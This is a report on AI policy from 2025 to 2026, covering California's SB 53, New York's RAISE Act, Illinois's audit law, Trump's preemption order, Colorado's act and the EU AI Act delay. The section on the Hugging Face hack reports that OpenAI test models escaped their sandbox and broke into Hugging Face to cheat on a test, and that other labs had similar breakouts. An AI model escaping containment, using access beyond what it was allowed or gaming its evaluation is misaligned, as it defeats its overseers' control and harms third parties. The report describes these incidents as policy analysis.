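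The critics had a point, because the plan imposed no new safety duties on American developers. It also left the decision to publish a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer", even though nobody can recall weights once they are public. But the plan gave developers less relief than "gift" implies, because Trump had already revoked the federal reporting duty in January, and the protection from state laws that OpenAI had asked for still needed an act of Congress.

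According to the Wilson Center, agencies had publicly completed seven of the 103 recommendations by 27 August 2026 and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33. They found the most progress on recommendations that a department could meet by issuing a document, and less on those that required money, construction or the cooperation of others. For example, CAISI could publish a report on DeepSeek by itself, while enforceable DNA screening depended on several agencies, the suppliers and every laboratory with a federal grant.

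## Frontier safety laws in California and New York, 2025 to 2026

States remained free to regulate AI after the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. They were the first American statutes to impose safety duties on frontier developers. Both rely on disclosure, and a company can release a model without state approval.

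### The origins of SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that its rules had to be based on evidence. He then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its report in June 2025. On 9 July, eight days after the Senate vote, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on the report to expand a smaller bill into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

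The working group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. Developers know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which officials can check. Legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later. Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, is one of the report's authors, so this is a sympathetic account.

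Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

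These duties concern *catastrophic risk*. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

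A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and when it uses outside assessors. It must also follow the framework, including any commitments the state would not otherwise have required. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

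All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
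- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such role must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give protected staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and update them monthly on any investigation.

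Only the state attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and the penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What SB 53 lost on the way

SB 1047 would have gone much further. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or damage, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a training run at the 10^26 threshold, which would cost roughly $139 million, the maximum penalties would have been about $14 million and $42 million.

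Wiener left most of this out of SB 53 from the start. Legislators then made changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

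In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, a mild substitute for SB 1047's shutdown rule. The final law contains neither. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes to the whistleblower rules in particular.

The pressure came mainly from business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in September, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further amendments. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) also attributed the weakening to industry lobbying. The committee's account of the changes does not mention China. Newsom had expressed a more general worry about curtailing innovation when he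 vetoed SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought an injunction to enforce this ban. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

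Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* traced the changes to pressure from the technology industry. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the result as closely tracking SB 53.

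| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
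| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for some safety staff | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
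| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped both before the amendments, which then removed a clause on distillation. In the June text, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This could have covered some Chinese copies of American models, but only if their developer had also spent more than $100 million training frontier models.

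The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and ask for more information. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with this office and pay its running costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is only a little like a licence, because the Act doesn't let the office refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

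### The companies and the China argument

Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI and Meta found good things in it but did not endorse it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 has a much narrower provision, under which the emergency office may accept a federal standard for incident reporting only if it is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

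Opponents used the China argument more openly against New York's bill, the RAISE Act. In June 2025 Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill would only hurt America while its adversaries were racing ahead. That August the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. In November the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. It argued that laws like his would help China win. Meta funded separate groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

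Newsom defended SB 53 by saying that California had shown it could regulate "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive", Tech Policy Press reported. The law had not yet taken effect, so he was mostly expressing confidence. Bores argued that companies had no economic reason to withdraw their models from New York. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the New York bill in the state senate, compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars (Gounardes, 2025).

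Anthropic gave a better answer, arguing that without a legal requirement, laboratories would feel pressure to cut back their safety disclosures to compete. A common duty removes some of that pressure. It does not address competition from Chinese laboratories outside the law's reach, but it takes very little time to meet. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, since a company can publish its report on the day it releases the model. Midha's complaint had more force against the June version of the RAISE Act, which could have stopped a release, but Hochul and the legislature later removed that power.

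### Do the laws only codify existing practice?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Brookings concluded that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. In the text of the law, California's legislators called such frameworks an industry best practice but found that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail.

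The usual reply is that a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, warned that many of them were quietly retreating from their commitments, KQED reported. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, called mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

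This reply is only partly convincing. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework's contents, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because it penalises them for breaking the promises they make.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general appears to have brought no public case under SB 53 by early December 2026.

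The number of incidents companies have reported is also unknown. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

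The incident was close to what the people who wrote SB 53 had feared. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said it fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the incident was reportable under the new state laws. One possible argument for requiring a report is that the models had deceived their developer, which can make an incident reportable even if nobody is injured.

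The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the hack. It would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. If Hochul had signed that version without a later start date, it would have taken effect in March 2026, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the hack. OpenAI could still have argued that a model in internal testing was not operating in New York.

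Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards. Reuters then connected OpenAI to another incident, from May, that the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local. The May incident is stronger evidence that California's threshold was too high than the Hugging Face hack is, because the public learned of the May incident from journalists.

### Stricter rules after the hack

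On 22 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presented this as a reversal. SB 53 already exempts smaller rivals from its main duties, and OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure of its own controls, so the request seems less likely to be an attempt to benefit from rules that burden those rivals. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

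Illinois went further than California and New York. On 6 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed the hack, Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues thought the law added to a patchwork of state laws, but in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine found the three states' laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

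The second view is more persuasive for frontier rules. California allows 15 days for a report and New York allows 72 hours, so a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers could give up that much of it. But the Illinois audits, the strictest duty in any of the three laws, do not begin until January 2028. CSIS also pointed to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

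California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit in its defence, though the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend rules on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. The bill he had vetoed two years earlier also covered audits and shutdown. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such new duties would generally need legislation, and Newsom leaves office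 in January 2027. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028.

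## The December 2025 order against state AI laws and its results

In November 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating over New York's RAISE Act, Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so members often use it for provisions that could not pass on their own. On 18 November Trump asked Congress to put a single federal AI standard in the bill or pass one separately, and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which required support from Democrats. Many of the state officials who had fought the summer moratorium also objected again. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another place for the measure.

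The law firm Ropes & Gray counted this as the second time in a year that Congress had declined to preempt state AI laws. The firm thought this record could hurt the government in court, because judges might infer that Congress did not mean to stop states from regulating AI.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him, he signed Executive Order 14365.

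### What Trump ordered

In the order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He did not name China. He complained that state laws created 50 different sets of rules, forced companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and sometimes regulated business in other states. Only the first complaint has much to do with a race. He named only one law, Colorado's, which covers the use of AI by employers, lenders and landlords, among others, and he did not explain how it slowed the laboratories that compete with DeepSeek.

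A draft that leaked in November had also attacked California's SB 53. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found that the White House had removed this passage from the final version, along with a dismissal of catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The White House had also added child safety to the subjects a federal law should cover. Bullock still thought officials would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but no longer considered this virtually certain.

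The order did not displace any state law, because the power to do that must come from Congress or the Constitution. Bullock noted that Trump did not claim otherwise. Trump instead gave officials tasks that might lead to preemption later or persuade states to back down without it. Even a good preemption argument changes nothing until a court accepts it, so companies had to keep obeying state law.

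| Task | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January, no court ruling |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently never published |
| Commerce notice denying some broadband money to listed states | 11 March 2026 | Apparently never issued |
| FTC statement on state laws and deception | 11 March 2026 | Draft released for comment on 1 July |
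| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Deadline never began to run |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Framework published 20 March, no statute |

### The lawsuits

Trump told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law interfered with interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful.

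The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court added that even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In September 2025 Andreessen Horowitz used this test against state AI proposals, arguing that bills such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to make people much safer.

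Bullock thought this argument would probably lose. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The Court said such laws generally survive unless they deliberately favour local businesses, and that legislators rather than judges should usually weigh this kind of cost and benefit. Most state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike, and SB 53 falls most heavily on companies based in California.

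Ropes & Gray added that a company can offer a modified AI model in one state, so the state can argue that it regulates only what happens there. That argument works for rules on a chatbot's answers, but less well for rules on how a company tests or secures a model, since the company cannot easily vary these practices by state.

The argument that state laws conflicted with existing federal regulations had a more basic weakness, because there were hardly any such regulations. Trump acknowledged in the order that a national standard did not yet exist.

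The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, found in June that no other agency had met its deadline. The law firm Baker Botts, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, described a process in which Commerce would name laws before the task force challenged them. Axios reported in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) that companies and state legislators were still waiting on 24 April to see which laws Commerce would choose. By mid-May the Justice Department had challenged Colorado's law in court.

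In August the Justice Department also supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point in someone else's case. The ban seems unlikely to help China in the AI race.

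Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That month, the Justice Department formed a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse, Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

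### The missing Commerce list

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, it had to list laws that made models "alter their truthful outputs" or that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

The free-speech argument probably threatened laws like SB 53 more than the commerce argument did. Courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as food ingredients. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is also more opinion than fact. California could reply that SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their own tests and precautions.

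Two Republican members of Congress, Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to Lutnick on 19 February to propose that the list include Colorado's act, the RAISE Act and a New York City rule on hiring software (Evans, 2026). They warned that America might otherwise cede AI dominance to "the Chinese Communist Party". They also objected to the RAISE Act's annual audit requirement, which legislators had already removed.

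The Commerce Department appears not to have published its evaluation of state AI laws on 11 March. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives that as the publication date and includes Colorado's act and SB 53 among the laws listed. But Axios reported six weeks later that the department had not completed or announced the evaluation, and the department did not answer Axios's questions. The Washington Legal Foundation found it still unpublished in June.

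Commerce's later statements also suggest it had not finished the work. Its broadband agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was supposed to use the list to decide which states could receive certain money. On 3 September, NTIA announced that other uses of the money "will be addressed in subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). That does not prove no list existed, but Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the year's preemption efforts did not mention one either.

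The missing list delayed other parts of the order. Commerce had no listed states to exclude from broadband funding, and the FCC's deadline could not begin.

### The threat to broadband money

Trump ordered Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" BEAD funds, as far as federal law allowed. This is money left over after states have paid to build internet connections, and they had hoped to spend it on things like digital skills, telehealth and cheaper service. About $21 billion remained, largely because the administration had told states to choose the cheapest technology. Divided equally among the 56 states and territories, that would come to

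$21 billion / 56 = $375 million each.

The Senate's version of the moratorium had offered each state about $8.5 million in new money, though accepting it could have put older grants at risk. Trump's order threatened money that states already expected, whether or not they accepted new money.

The order relied on the legal theory that Commerce may set conditions on the money it distributes. To connect the condition to broadband, Trump told the department to explain how differing state AI laws threatened the construction of internet networks. Bullock found this implausible, since a transparency rule for AI companies does not stop anyone from laying cable. Congress had also set a formula for dividing BEAD money and had not authorised the department to withhold it over unrelated policies.

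In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island set a precedent that favored the states. It ruled against the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants. The court held that the condition exceeded the department's powers, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending.

But Congress made BEAD decisions unusually hard to challenge. It exempted them from the general law on agency procedure, and a court reviewing a case under the BEAD statute can overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around this by arguing that Commerce had acted outside the statute. Bullock thought both sides had plausible arguments and that the threat could work even if it was illegal, because a state might wait years for its money while the courts decided.

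Commerce did not carry out the threat in the months that followed. On 10 February Lutnick told senators that he would spend the money "according to the statute". Asked how that fitted with the AI order, he said he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). At the end of June NTIA head Arielle Roth promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The notice of 3 September offered some of the money for more construction. A day later, NTIA said that further guidance on other uses was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that six senators, including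 Republicans, Democrats and an independent, were still pressing for that guidance on 30 September.

The administration used BEAD money against other state laws. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in November California accepted $1.4 billion for broadband construction but disputed the conditions, which affected its rules on telephone service and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) says that acceptance would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. A similar condition on AI laws was therefore a credible threat, even though Commerce had not imposed one.

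Trump also told every agency to consider whether it could deny discretionary grants to states with AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Bullock estimated that such grants to state and local governments totaled more than $250 billion a year, but expected that agencies could not withhold most of the money because Congress had not tied it to AI policy. Trump set no deadline for this review.

### The two commissions

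The order asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices would preempt state laws that require companies to change a model's truthful outputs. The theory was that a company would deceive its customers if a state made it adjust accurate results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

Colorado's act shows the weakness of this theory. It covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. Suppose hiring software ranked women lower because an employer had mostly hired men in the past. If existing civil rights law prohibited that ranking, the act would require reasonable care to prevent it. The corrected ranking would not mislead anyone, and under the FTC's own precedents, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. States also enforce their own consumer laws alongside the FTC's, often in cooperation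 with it. Bullock knew of no case in which the commission had used its ban on deception to preempt a state's consumer or civil rights law.

The FTC missed its March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft, which called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The draft was still a proposal at the end of November, and a final version would not preempt any state law by itself. A company could cite it in court, but judges would not have to follow it.

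The FCC's task mattered more for frontier safety, because a federal disclosure standard could have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC's legal basis was even weaker than the FTC's, because the Communications Act covers telecommunications services, not AI models. Bullock cited Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who had studied this route and called it a "Quixotic exercise in futility".

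### The framework for Congress

Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with his policy. This had the soundest legal basis of the order's tasks, because Congress can preempt state AI laws, but it was difficult to find the votes in Congress.

Trump excluded some state laws from the recommendation: those on child safety, data centres and other computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. He left room to add other topics. The Center for Data Innovation's *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (2025) praised these exclusions as "sensible boundaries" that left states room to make policy. But Bullock noted that they applied only to the recommendation. The Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could still put one on its list.

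The White House published its four-page framework on 20 March 2026, calling again for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and thought Republicans would struggle to fit everything into one bipartisan bill. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress had not enacted it by early December, when the sponsors of a leading House bill were considering floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

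### What other states did

States kept regulating AI after the order, though it may have discouraged some. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29, though ten of the states without new laws were still in session.

Bullock had expected the funding threat to work best on small conservative states, which need broadband money and have political reasons to avoid a fight with Trump. The early figures show little sign of this. Among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, 61% of Republican states had passed an AI law by July, compared with 69% of Democratic states. States without a new law had about $179 million more in BEAD broadband money on average than states with one. But if California,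 which passed AI laws later in the year, is counted among the states with new laws, those states have about $94 million more on average.

The subjects of the laws changed more clearly. Fourteen states, eight run by Republicans and six by Democrats, passed rules for companion chatbots or similar services. Many of these rules protect children, a subject Trump had told his advisers to leave alone. Babwah Brennen thought Trump's exceptions might have softened the order's chilling effect, but that the subject would have attracted legislators anyway. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that legislators had moved away from broad rules on AI bias partly because governors had vetoed or blocked earlier attempts as too hard on the industry.

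White House officials also phoned state legislators, especially in Republican states, to ask for changes to bills. Axios described this as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". The calls may have had more effect than the formal parts of the order, because a legislator can drop a clause after a call from the president's staff without anyone having to defend a legal theory in court.

### Colorado's act and its replacement

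Colorado's 2024 act, SB 205, applied to AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, document a system's data and limits for customers, and tell the attorney general if they learned that the system had discriminated.

Businesses using such systems had more duties. They needed a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment, with some exemptions for small companies. They had to tell people before using AI to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the business had to explain why, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

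When Polis signed the act, he warned of a "complex regulatory regime". By June 2025, although a Democrat, he supported a federal moratorium. In August 2025 he called a special session to revise the act. Legislators could not agree on substantial changes, so they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In October Polis convened a working group to try again.

xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the act in court in the months before it was due to start. Ropes & Gray had described the two routes open to them. A company can ask a federal court to stop state officials from enforcing a law if it faces a credible threat of penalties, and the federal government can join such a case or bring its own.

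On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notice requirements. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The original duties never took effect, and no court ruled on whether they were constitutional.

Polis asked for revisions to the act 19 months before Trump's order, and the legislature postponed it more than three months before the order. Federal pressure therefore cannot explain why Colorado wanted to change the act. Even some opponents of preemption by executive order disliked the law. Bullock, who expected Colorado to win if the FTC's theory reached court, called the act "a pretty bad law" with a "headache-inducing" list of documentation duties.

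Business groups had also been fighting the act for two years. Evans and Langworthy cited a forecast by the Common Sense Institute, a free-market think tank, that Colorado could lose 40,000 jobs and more than $4 billion in state GDP by 2030 because of the act. The job losses would be more than 1% of the state's roughly three million jobs, which seems very high for a law that mainly required care, assessments and notices. But smaller costs would still matter to a business that had to make yearly assessments of software it had bought from another company.

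Federal pressure may have affected the timing. Legislators who had failed to agree in 2025 did so five months after Trump singled out their law, and the lawsuits made it riskier to leave the law alone. But they also had their own deadlines, since the regular session ended in May and the act was due to take effect on 30 June. When they reached agreement, Commerce had published no list and withheld no broadband money over AI laws, and the Justice Department's challenge was probably only a few weeks old.

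The defects of Colorado's act and the opposition of local businesses were therefore probably the main causes, and federal pressure a smaller one. Other states faced the same threats from Trump, but California kept SB 53, and Illinois enacted its stricter frontier law less than eight weeks after Colorado gave way. Competition with China played little part, except in letters and orders from Washington.

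## The European Union's delay of its AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The EU and Colorado both postponed their rules on AI in hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions, but only the EU kept most of the duties. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the EU's rules were due to start, and delayed them to December 2027. European leaders justified the regulation on grounds of competitiveness. It also added two bans and left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged.

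### From the Draghi report to a proposed delay

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, published a report on European competitiveness at the European Commission's request. He argued that Europe had to close its innovation gap with the United States and China, especially in advanced technology. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and complained, among other things, that the AI Act put extra duties on models above a threshold of computing power.

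In November 2024, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the Omnibus. From February 2025, the Commission proposed ten packages to simplify EU law on subjects including farming, defence and AI.

The first AI measure the Commission dropped was the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. To win damages, a job applicant unlawfully rejected by an employer's software, for example, would normally have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault led to the rejection, which is hard when only the company can see how the software works. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant then showed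 that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the result, unless the company proved otherwise.

The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. The announcement came on the day Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, so it looked like a concession to Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied this and told the Financial Times that she wanted to cut red tape to make Europe more competitive. The official reason is also credible, because the proposal had made little progress in more than two years. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering it through Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

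Victims of faulty AI still have some protection. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data, even if nobody was at fault. But it does not cover discrimination, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the AI Act that would cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

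The Commission changed its mind on the high-risk rules within five months. In August the European standards bodies missed their extended deadline for technical standards. In September Draghi called for a pause in applying the Act "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law. In October the leaders of the member states asked the Commission to simplify digital rules quickly. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI and separate changes to data and privacy law. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the data and privacy changes when the AI omnibus took effect.

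### How the amendment passed

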